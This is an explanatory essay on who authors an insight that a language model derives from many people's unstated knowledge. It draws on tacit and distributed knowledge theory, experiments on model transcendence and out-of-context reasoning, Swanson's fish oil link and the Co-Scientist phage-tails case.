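# Who authors an insight that an AI synthesized from many people's unarticulated knowledge

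## Knowledge that a group has and no member has stated

Large language models are computer programs that produce text after learning from the writing of very many people. Some of what they produce appears nowhere in that writing. An emergent insight is a true and useful statement that a model derives from many people's contributions but that none of those people had made. It is unclear who, if anyone, is the author of such an insight, whom to credit or pay for it, and whose permission the developer (the organisation that trains the model) needed. The answers depend partly on what the contributors, the people whose writing or recorded behaviour the model learned from, already knew.

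Suppose a developer trains a model on the free-text notes of 100 hospital nurses, and the model outputs a real warning sign: patients who leave meals unfinished and keep asking the time tend to deteriorate within two days. No nurse had ever stated this, in the notes or aloud. The nurses had written down ordinary details, such as half a lunch left on the tray, a patient asking the time again, and a transfer to intensive care on Thursday. The notes of any 60 of the nurses would have been enough for the model to produce the same warning sign.

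A language model starts as a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, software gives the function a stretch of text, the function assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the software adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have had a higher probability. The software repeats this across the whole collection of text. Nothing in the procedure tells the model to look for warning signs, but an earlier note about an untouched lunch makes a later note that the patient got worse easier to predict, if the two really go together, so numbers that capture the connection improve the predictions. The software adjusts the same numbers for every nurse's notes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that a model trained this way mimics a group of people rather than any single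 person, and in their experiments models could combine facts that did not all appear in any one source.

Knowledge that shows in what people do or record, but that nobody has put into words, comes in at least four kinds. They differ in who has the knowledge, if anyone does, so whether the nurses knew the warning sign before it appeared in the model's output depends on which kind it was.

### Skill that its owner cannot explain

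The best-known kind is tacit knowledge, which is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully explain. The often-quoted phrase "we can know more than we can tell" comes from *The Tacit Dimension* by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher who set out much of the theory in an article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may ride well while believing a wrong account of it. In Polanyi's analysis, she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts that she is aware of only through their effects. Recognition works the same way. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they cannot use the lists until they have practised at the bedside. The British police of Polanyi's day kept slides of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only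 one clue among others. Yet a witness who cannot identify a man from a photograph may still recognise him at an identification parade.

Polanyi granted that an outsider can sometimes supply the missing words. Motion studies, in which an observer breaks down a skilled movement, identify some of the acts that make up the skill. He thought this was consistent with his view because, before the study, the skilled person already knew how to perform those acts and could not have told anyone what they were. He added that such studies are always incomplete, since nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments. Skilled people can also misreport what they know. In one experiment he describes, subjects glimpsed nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned.

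The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he divides Polanyi's category into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, a split he explains in a reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because people are keeping a secret or haven't realized that a newcomer needs telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is the body's, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is a grasp of how one's society does things. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how flawed a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people around the baker accept. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but that nobody can spell out the third "as far as we can foresee".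 In practice the three are mixed, and they feel alike to a learner. A call-centre worker who can hear that a caller is about to lose patience is probably drawing on more than one of them.

Collective tacit knowledge is hard to classify as something that individuals know. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reads Collins as locating it in society, whose members' brains connect somewhat as neurones do within one brain, and as treating the individual as a kind of parasite on it. Still, any competent baker can draw on it at will, so a single person has it, or at least has the use of it.

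### Facts that add up only together

Knowledge can also be divided among many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy runs on is "not given to anyone in its totality" and exists only as scattered, often contradictory fragments. For example, a shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Prices let people use such fragments without anyone having to know the whole, let alone state it. When a source of tin fails, the price rises and thousands of users economise, most of them without learning why.

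Logicians have a more precise notion, distributed knowledge, for cases where the fragments jointly imply something. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines it this way: a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. Suppose Ana knows that the 7:40 train is not running (p). Ben has not heard about the train, but he knows that if the 7:40 is not running, the surgeon will be late (p implies q). Neither knows that the surgeon will be late (q), but together they have distributed knowledge of it.

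In the usual model of this, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation she cannot rule out. Two statements, each true or false, give four possible situations.

| Situation | Ana, who knows p | Ben, who knows that p implies q | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | allows | allows | allow |
| p true, q false | allows | excludes | exclude |
| p false, q true | excludes | allows | exclude |
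| p false, q false | excludes | allows | exclude |

Ana does not know q, because she has not ruled out a situation in which the train is not running and the surgeon arrives on time. Ben does not know it either, because for all he knows the train is running and the surgeon is on it. Together, their exclusions leave only the top row, where q is true. Formally, the situations open to a group G are the intersection of the situations open to each member, and G has distributed knowledge of q (written D<sub>G</sub>q) when q is true throughout that intersection.

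Halpern and Moses treat distributed knowledge as the lowest level in a hierarchy of group knowledge. Above it comes "someone in the group knows q", then "everyone knows q", then "everyone knows that everyone knows q", and so on up to common knowledge, which requires every such statement to be true. They call the step from distributed knowledge of a fact to a level where somebody explicitly knows it fact discovery. Their example is a program that detects deadlock, a standstill in a network of computers. A model that gave a hospital a fact its nurses' notes jointly imply would also be performing fact discovery.

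A group can have this kind of knowledge without any particular member being essential. *Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) describes a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny faces up, Bob learns the same about the quarter, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two could work it out together. The nurses are a larger and less tidy example, since any 60 of them would do.

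### A pattern that only pooled records show

They are an untidy version because the warning sign is a matter of frequencies and does not follow from the notes in the way that the surgeon's lateness follows from what Ana and Ben know. To put invented numbers on the invented case, suppose that each nurse looked after four patients of her own who left their meals and kept asking the time, and that 20 per cent of such patients deteriorate within two days, against 10 per cent of other patients. On average a nurse would see 0.8 deteriorations among her four instead of 0.4, and she has a 41 per cent chance of seeing none. She could not tell from her own experience that the sign is real. Sixty nurses have 240 such patients between them, of whom about 48 deteriorate, where the ordinary rate would give 24. Chance typically moves that 24 up or down by only four or five, so an excess of 24 is very hard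 to attribute to chance, and it hardly matters which sixty nurses they are. With ten nurses the figures are 8 against 4, and anyone who searched their notes for patterns would find many coincidences of that size.

The only thing that strictly follows from the notes is a count of how many patients showed the sign and how many of those got worse. The prediction that the sign will hold for the next patient goes beyond that count, and could be false even if every note were accurate. The warning sign is therefore distributed knowledge only if "follows from" includes good statistical inference as well as proof. A second difference is that distributed knowledge concerns what the members know at a given time, and a nurse who wrote "asked the time again" three winters ago has probably forgotten it. The notes can support a conclusion that the nurses' present memories would not, even if the nurses pooled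 them perfectly.

Hayek would have doubted that records could hold much of this. He meant knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, which "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because whoever compiles the statistics has to lump together cases that differ in just the ways that may matter. A form with a tick-box for "ate lunch" supports his argument, but free-text notes fit it less well. The nurse writes down what struck her in her own words, and a model can learn from her sentences without anyone choosing categories first, though his argument still holds for whatever she did not write.

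### An experience without a name

Sometimes people know about something but have no word for it. In 1974 Carmita Wood, an administrative assistant in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, quit her job because a professor there would not stop touching her. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts what followed. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. The next year she sought help from Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a speak-out and needed a name for the subject to advertise it, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

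The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her central example of hermeneutical injustice, the subject of *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006). People suffer it when they cannot make an important experience intelligible, to themselves or to others, largely because society has excluded their group from shaping shared concepts. Fricker held that Wood herself could not fully make sense of the treatment. Clanchy reports that later commentators find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take the matter to a feminist group in particular. Their objection seems right. Wood knew well enough what the professor had done to her, but she lacked a concept that the official would recognise.

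Putting the thing into words at the meeting helped even the women who already knew their own part of it. Afterwards each of them knew that the others knew, and they could act on it together. Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show a similar effect. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that she is. Both say no. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have said yes, so when he asks again, both say yes. They could not have worked this out without his remark, because until he spoke, neither child knew that the other knew somebody was muddy.

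### Unstated and unheld knowledge

The knowledge in a cyclist's balance and in Wood's experience is unstated, but somebody already has it. A patient observer who worked with one cyclist might put a good part of it into words, and the cyclist might agree that this is what she does. No amount of questioning would get the surgeon's lateness out of Ana, or the warning sign out of any one nurse, because none of them has that knowledge. Knowledge of this sort is unheld, and whoever puts it into words is telling every contributor something new.

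Writing down what a skilled person knows but cannot say seems different from using records she happened to leave to work out something she had no inkling of. Arguments about credit and consent lead to different conclusions in the two cases. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Before the women in Farley's group compared notes, each knew her own experience, but none knew that it had happened to them all.

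The nurses' warning sign is one of the pooled patterns, so it is unheld. Nothing in the case requires any nurse to have known it tacitly, since each may have had only her own four patients to go on, too few to reveal the pattern. Some of the older nurses might still have been acting on it, checking on such patients a little more often without being able to say why. Polanyi's shock syllables make that easy to believe. The notes might even be a trace of it, since a nurse has to find a question about the time worth writing down before any model can learn from it. If so, the insight would be partly tacit, and those nurses would have a claim on it that their colleagues lack.

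### Whether the group itself knows

People naturally say that a hospital or a profession knows something, but philosophers disagree about whether to take this literally. On the simplest view, a group knows something when enough of its members do. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives a counterexample. Of 99 prison guards, a third have good reason to believe that only Alan is planning an escape, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 believe that one of the three is planning an escape, but for each man, two-thirds of the guards believe he is not. If the majority's beliefs count as the group's, the group believes that one of the three is planning an escape and also that Alan, Bart and Chris are not.

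On the rival view, groups have states of their own, which come from what members jointly accept. The essay objects that a tobacco company could then rid itself of unwelcome evidence if its members agreed to ignore it. The essay takes a position in between, on which groups are knowers in their own right, but what a group is justified in believing must rest on what at least some of its members are justified in believing, and those members' grounds must be consistent with one another.

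Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, goes further and holds that science can know something no individual knows. According to Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Bird's view is that the scientific community knows a truth if the relevant scientists can access it and the community has ways of producing statements, filtering out false ones, and using the results to guide action. For example, if Dr. Q. makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, science never knew it, although she did. Dr. N. publishes her discovery, and everyone forgets it after her death. No individual knows it any longer, but on Bird's view science still does, because the paper can be found. Jennifer Lackey replies that a community would be irrational to act as if a result were true when none of its members was aware of it, so the community is at most in a position to know it.

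Povich answers with an example in which one automatic system searches old papers for sound results, finds Dr. N.'s, and passes it to another system, which recommends a new drug based on it. Somebody then clicks "approve". The community has acted sensibly on the result, though no member was aware of it. Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, likewise allow that devices that store or process information can be part of what makes a group a knower.

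For tacit skill, the literal reading is easy to defend but uninformative. Nurses know how to calm a frightened patient, but a doubter can fairly say this means only that each nurse knows how. Collective tacit knowledge is the exception because, if Taber reads Collins correctly, society has it first. Collins himself is uneasy about this. He wants to treat knowledge as a stuff that people pass around, but he also says that only humans are knowers, and he admits that something there is "not quite squared-away".

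The literal reading is weak in Ana and Ben's case. Logicians do write that the group knows q, and they find this usage helpful when they analyse computer networks. But Baltag and Smets describe distributed knowledge as only a potential attitude of the group, something the members could come to know if they shared all their information. Fagin and colleagues (1995), in *Introduction and Overview*, describe it as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. In their sense of the word, knowledge is ascribed by an outsider, even to wires, and the knower need not be able to answer a question. In the standard model, everyone also knows all the logical consequences of what they know, so anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Fagin and colleagues concede that this is unreasonable in general. Ana and Ben were only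 in a position to find out q, and neither could have told the operating theatre to wait.

After the meeting, the women in Farley's group knew together, on any of these views, that the treatment was common among them. Before it, a defender of group knowledge could say at most that they knew the separate facts that showed it.

In the nurses' case, the answer changes over time. Before anyone analysed the notes, the case did not meet even Bird's generous conditions. Dr. N.'s paper stated her result, but no page of the notes states the warning sign, and nothing in the hospital was turning the notes into a claim that people could check or use. Anyone who insisted that the nurses knew would have to rely on the stretched sense of distributed knowledge, and on an idea of knowing that sets no requirements for the knower.

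Suppose the hospital then adopts the model, checks the sign against what happens to patients, and pages a doctor whenever it appears. A follower of Bird can say that the hospital knows, whether or not anyone on the staff has read the sentence. On the in-between view, the hospital knows only once some of the staff have good reason to believe it. On either view, the knower is the hospital, including its procedures and its machine, rather than the hundred nurses whose notes went into the model. The nurses may not even be a group in the relevant sense. In *Who Knows?*, Kallestrup argues that groups with an organisational structure can know what their members do not. The nurses have no such structure, because all they have in common is that a developer obtained their notes.

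## How a model comes to state what no contributor stated

The nurses never compared notes, so their observations were combined only in training. A model trained on many people's writing may repeat the best answer somebody wrote down or output one nobody wrote down, and a user can rarely tell which. Most research on the subject starts from the broader question of how a program built to imitate people can do better than all of them.

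Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, named this effect and defined it. A model transcends its contributors if its average score on a test is higher than the average score of the best of them. In symbols, let f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>k</sub> be the contributors, each treated as a function that gives the probability of every possible answer to a question. Let h be the model, and let R stand for the average score over the test questions. Transcendence means that

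R(h) > max<sub>i</sub> R(f<sub>i</sub>).

Transcendence is a looser notion than emergent insight. A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well will outscore each of its contributors on a mixed test, even if specialists have already published every answer it gives. A model could also produce a new, true statement yet score below its best contributor overall. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways to transcend: a model can average out people's errors, draw on whoever knows the topic, or combine facts that different people hold. Only combining facts produces answers that no contributor could have given.

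### Averaging out independent errors

Abreu and colleagues took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. This let them control exactly what each simulated expert knew. Each expert had its own copy of the network, in which some facts were right and the rest named a wrong entity of the same kind, such as the wrong country. A program turned each copy into paragraphs of simple sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and then had it complete sentences about the true facts.

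When each expert had a random 20 per cent of the facts right, a model trained on data from 100 of them got more than 80 per cent right. The gain depends on how a program uses the model's probabilities to pick words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 experts name the right capital of a country, and the other 80 name 40 wrong towns, two experts to each. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right capital a probability of 20 per cent. A program that picks answers according to those probabilities will be right one time in five, like the average expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all contributors cover the same questions equally, an exact imitation always scores the average of the contributors' scores, so it cannot score higher than the best contributor.

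A setting called temperature (τ) solves this by making the likeliest answers even likelier. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the right capital's chance rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and at τ = 0.25 it is above 99 per cent. Close to zero, the program always picks the most popular answer, as a vote would.

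Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in chess. They trained models on games from Lichess, a free online chess server, without giving them the rules, and left out every player above a certain rating. At low temperature, models that had seen only players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and because different people blunder differently, the vote removes many of the blunders, though not those that everyone makes. A model that had seen players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

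In the invented world, about a fifth of the experts already had the right answer to any given question, but no expert alone could tell it apart from the errors. Pooling their answers picked out an existing statement and did not create a new one. Chess is less clear-cut. Positions rarely repeat after about the fifteenth move, so the models must often have extended the vote to positions that none of the players had faced.

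### Drawing on whoever knows the topic

A vote fails when most people share a misconception. The model can still do well if those who know a subject write about it more than others do. For two contributors, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence then requires the average of

(r<sub>a</sub>(x) − r<sub>b</sub>(x)) × (g<sub>a</sub>(x) − g<sub>b</sub>(x))

over the test questions x to be positive. Here r<sub>a</sub>(x) is the score that a can expect on question x, and g<sub>a</sub>(x) is the probability that a piece of writing on x comes from a. Put simply, whoever is better on a question should also tend to be the one who writes about it.

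Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each score 0.9 in their own field and 0.1 in the other's (these numbers are also invented). On a test that is half law and half cryptography, each averages 0.5. If each writes 80 per cent of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the text exactly, without sharpening the odds, scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If each writes half of the text about each field, the model scores 0.5.

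In the matching experiment, each expert had only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts right, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model came close to a perfect score, and it did worse the more they strayed from it. Here too a specialist had written down each right answer, though it may be new to a user.

### Combining facts that no single person held

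Suppose one person knows which town a poet was born in, and another knows who is mayor of that town. Neither can name the mayor of the poet's birthplace. The mayor's identity is distributed knowledge, like the surgeon's lateness in Ana and Ben's case, and a model that names the mayor states something neither of them could have written.

Abreu and colleagues tested such two-step questions with a larger model, a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and, to teach it the form of the answer, on up to 80,000 two-step statements in which both facts belonged to one expert. Then they asked it about pairs of facts that no single expert had. The model was almost perfect on the single facts but got only 34 per cent of these questions right. Shortcuts that don't combine facts, such as always naming the mayor who appears most often, would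 have got about 20 per cent.

According to the researchers, training favours combining facts because, past a certain number of two-step answers, it is simpler to store each fact once, along with a general way of chaining them, than to memorise every answer separately. This fits their finding that accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Varying the wording of the single facts brought accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out its reasoning produced by far the largest gain, taking accuracy above 60 per cent. Once the model has written the name of the town, some expert could answer the rest of the question, so the model can draw on that expert's knowledge.

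### Patterns spread over many records

The nurses' warning sign fits none of the three. There were no opinions about it to average and no specialist to draw on, and no two notes imply it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides closer evidence. It studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from material that was in its training data but is not in the user's prompt.

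Researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already learned general geography, on about 25,000 short statements. Each gave the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with names like "City 50337". The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added some error to the distances. No single statement was enough to identify a place. When asked afterwards which city "City 50337" was, the model could answer that it was Paris, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. Over all five places, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. To answer, the model needed both the distances and the geography it had learned earlier from other people's writing, so those people were contributors as well.

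An experiment with biased coins is the closest to the nurses' case. Each training example showed the result of one flip, and the models had to learn whether the coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling those apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so only the examples taken together contained the information. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin. From this difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all 8 with GPT-4.

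The models did worse on other tasks. After seeing pairs of inputs and outputs, they could write a correct definition of most simple rules, such as "add 14", but they struggled with rules that both multiply and add. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed rules, the models did better than chance at picking out which two, but still poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage anything much more complex outside such specially built datasets. Hospital notes would be harder than their coins, because a warning sign has no label like "City 50337" to mark it as something to find.

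### What newer models can combine

Other tests with small models gave weaker results. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, taught a Llama 2 model the birth years of fictional people, then asked whether two of them were born in the same year. It was right 50.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. When the prompt contained the facts, the model was always right on this task and scored between 85 and 100 per cent on the others. So it could do the reasoning but failed to retrieve the two facts together.

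In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) gave two small models new words and taught them only the minimum needed to infer the answers, for example that each item in a chain is smaller than the next. The results were inconclusive. With examples beyond that minimum, the models scored 60 and 65 per cent, against a baseline of 49.

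*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a related result for larger models. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not fully solve a task that required them to work out a hidden structure from the prompt and then use it, though many did markedly better than openly available models. This is a different skill, since the material was in the prompt. All these experiments are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are newer than any of those tested.

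Difficulty combining facts silently may also matter less than it used to, because current systems seldom have to do it. They search for documents, place them in the prompt and write out their reasoning at length, and even the small models of 2024 did well under those conditions. The likelier obstacle now is finding the right two documents among millions.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

People did this before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, was reading about Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up. Medical papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually viscous and their platelets quick to clump. Separate papers on diet reported that fish oil reduced both viscosity and clumping. The two literatures did not cite each other, and Swanson was the first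 to publish the suggestion that fish oil might help with Raynaud's. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

This inference has the same form as the one about the mayor of the poet's birthplace. Fish oil affects the blood, and the state of the blood affects the disease, so perhaps fish oil affects the disease. The published papers implied only a hypothesis worth testing, because a treatment can improve a measurement without helping the patient. Three years later, DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a small controlled trial in which fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others.

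Swanson could show that his link was new because he knew both sets of papers and could look for any paper that connected them. But the user of a language model usually starts with a statement and no list of sources.

### Paraphrase that passes for novelty

Experts are easily fooled about whether a model's idea is new. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, specialists rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that 50 machine-written documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' method, four example proposals that Si and colleagues had released, and ten papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist.

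The experts scored each document from 1, completely original, to 5, where the method matched that of one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method was a mixture from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of the 50 documents. The total was 18, or 36 per cent, including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The experts found only two documents completely original. Of Si and colleagues' four published examples, one got a confirmed 5 and another a confirmed 4.

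None of the documents acknowledged its source. Those that scored 5 had all passed an automatic check in which a language model searches for similar papers and compares them with the proposal. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o paraphrase known papers, and found commercial and academic detection tools inadequate even at catching these paraphrases.

The 24 per cent figure covers only proposals about language technology from 2024 models, and human proposals might also fare badly with a reader who assumes plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi think the figure is more likely too low than too high, because the experts had limited time to search. The more durable finding is that a specialist's sense that an idea is new is poor evidence of novelty unless the specialist has tried to find the idea elsewhere. The score of 4 is also a useful reminder that combined parts of three papers are an insight only if they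 support something that none of the three contains, as the papers Swanson combined did. Whether uncredited reuse also wrongs the earlier authors is a separate question.

### The phage tails

In early 2025 a Google system answered a question that a laboratory had studied for years. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs that exploit phages. A cf-PICI builds its own shell but has no tail, the part a phage uses to get its DNA into a bacterium. Identical cf-PICIs turn up in very different species of bacteria, and the team wanted to know how they get there. The answer is that the shells can attach to the tails of phages other than the one that helped produce them (He and colleagues, 2025, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*).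 The paper's preprint describes shells that leave the cell without tails and encounter tails later.

While its work was still unpublished, Penadés's team put the question to Co-Scientist, in which several copies of Google's Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Penadés explained in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research* that a fair trial needed a question his team had already explored. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the top answer matched the team's hypothesis, which nobody in the team had shared. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) described the result as evidence that AI can be a "creative engine".

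Much of the answer was already in print. Two years earlier, Penadés's own group had reported that cf-PICIs make their own shells and take only tails from phages (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*). *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary in the same journal issue, repeated the point. Penadés has since said that everything was already published in separate pieces and that the system put them together.

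Accounts differ on how much help Co-Scientist had. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that it had "only minimal background information". Horizons, in *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), reported that it had the research question, the introduction and the list of references. The list presumably included the 2023 paper that the new work builds on. The people who posed the question also knew the answer, and a well-framed question narrows the search. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University in London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI combined existing information into something new, and urged caution about the study.

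Even so, the 2023 paper does not contain the hypothesis. It stops short of proposing that cf-PICIs take tails from the phages of many species and so get into those species. That is a short step from taking tails at all, but the researchers did not take it quickly. They at first assumed that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages in the same cell. The system may have succeeded because it did not make that assumption. The episode therefore looks like Swanson's case, with most of the pieces in one paper and a conjecture to complete them. The hypothesis is an emergent insight only in a loose sense, since contributors had already stated it, though not anywhere the model could have read it.

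### Tracing a statement to its sources

A reader can classify a model's statement by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

| Question | How to check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does any one source state it, in whatever words? | Have specialists search for a match, then ask the authors of the closest work | The proposals that scored 5 with Gupta and Pruthi's experts |
| Do a few sources together imply it, or at least suggest it? | List them, then leave out each in turn and see whether the step still works | Fish oil and Raynaud's disease; the phage tails |
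| Is it only a pattern in the pool? | Leave out large random parts of the records and see whether the pattern survives | The biased coins; the nurses' warning sign |

The checks differ because the findings depend on their sources in different ways. Swanson's link disappears without the papers on fish oil, but the nurses' warning sign remains when any 40 nurses are left out. Leaving a source out of a trained model means retraining the model without it or estimating what that would have produced, which is much harder than setting aside a paper.

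A no to the first question is always provisional, since Gottweis, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on freely available papers and can miss earlier work behind a paywall. Sometimes the answer is partly yes. When Co-Scientist proposed a drug called KIRA6 for a form of leukaemia, it noted that researchers had considered targeting the same protein in that disease, but not with that drug, and rated the idea as moderately novel. The drug then inhibited several leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory.

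If the answer to all three questions is no, the model may have made the statement up, or it may have obtained the statement from a calculation or experiment carried out after training. In the second case, the statement came only partly from the contributors' writing.

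## What makes someone the author of an insight

The warning sign came from the nurses' notes, but being the source of an insight does not make someone its author. A doctor bases a diagnosis on what a patient's body does, and nobody regards the patient as its co-author. An author is, roughly, someone who originated a statement and answers for it. A person who writes a report alone does both of these things and several others, so there is seldom any reason to ask which of them make her the author, but there is when a language model does some of them.

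### Five parts of authorship

Authoring a statement involves five roles: originating the claim, controlling its form, putting it into words, endorsing it as true, and answering for it. Controlling the form means deciding how general or cautious the claim is and what it leaves out. Answering for it means defending it when people object and withdrawing it if it proves wrong.

Different people can word a statement, shape it, endorse it and answer for it. A ghostwriter finds the words for a politician's memoirs and an editor may decide much of their form, yet readers treat the politician as the author, so wording and form probably matter least. Endorsement isn't enough, since the signatories of an open letter endorse it without having thought of any of it. Answering for a statement matters more. Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* compares publishing a paper with asserting something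 in conversation. Someone who asserts a claim should believe it and know it to be true, keep it consistent with the other things she says, and defend it or take it back when challenged.

Suppose a ward manager learned of the warning sign by asking the model which patients the night staff should check more often. The candidates for authorship compare as follows when the answer appears on her screen.

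| Candidate | Originates the content | Controls the form | Puts it into words | Endorses it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each nurse | Supplied a little of the evidence | No | No | No, she has not heard of it | No |
| The nurses as a body | Supplied all the notes | No | No | No, they have no way to | No |
| The ward manager | Supplied the question | Slightly | No | Not yet | Not yet |
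| The developer | Built the system | Only in general, through training | No | No | For the system, but not for this claim |
| The model | Derived the pattern | Yes | Yes | Only in appearance | No |

No candidate in the table both originates the claim and takes responsibility for it, so at that moment the insight seems to have no author.

The model comes closest on the first three counts. It can also output text defending or retracting the sentence if a user asks. But nobody can hold it to what it output last week or make it bear the consequences of a mistake.

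Some people would call the ward manager the author. In *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, from Northeastern Global News, the computer scientist Saiph Savage says that "the author is the mind that frames the problem". That is plausible when the framing contains much of the insight. If the manager had asked whether patients who leave their lunch and keep asking the time are likely to get worse, the hypothesis would have been hers and the model would only have checked it. But anyone in charge of a ward could have asked her actual question. *Who Gets Credit for the Idea in the Age of Generative AI?* (2026), from Loughborough University's Centre for AI in Education, argues that in research teams, whoever frames a project early on often loses the credit to those who carry it out, and that AI may make this worse by making it easy to turn an overheard idea into a finished paper.

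Although the manager did not originate the sign, she can still take on some of an author's duties later. If she checks it against patient outcomes and circulates it under her own name, she endorses it and takes responsibility for it.

### The argument for the nurses

Someone who thinks that the contributors are the real authors could argue like this:

1. Whoever originates the content of a statement is its author.
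2. The content of the warning sign came from the nurses.
3. Nobody else supplied any of it.

If all three premises are true, the nurses are the authors and the model is at most their ghostwriter.

If origination settles authorship, people can end up authoring claims they reject. Habgood-Coote describes a large team that works hard on a data set, which one member then uses to support a controversial claim that many of the others believe is false. Those members deserve credit for their work, but listing them as authors would have them asserting something they don't believe. Similarly, a nurse who heard about the warning sign might think it was nonsense.

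A more serious objection challenges the premise that the content came from the nurses. A nurse recorded an unfinished lunch, a question about the time and perhaps a transfer to intensive care. No nurse supplied the fact that makes these details a warning sign, which is that such patients get worse more often than others, because that fact is about the whole collection of notes.

A defender can reply that nobody had to add the relation, because the finished notes already fixed how often patients of this kind got worse. In the same way, once a hundred people have written down their heights, their average height is fixed, and whoever calculates it adds nothing to it.

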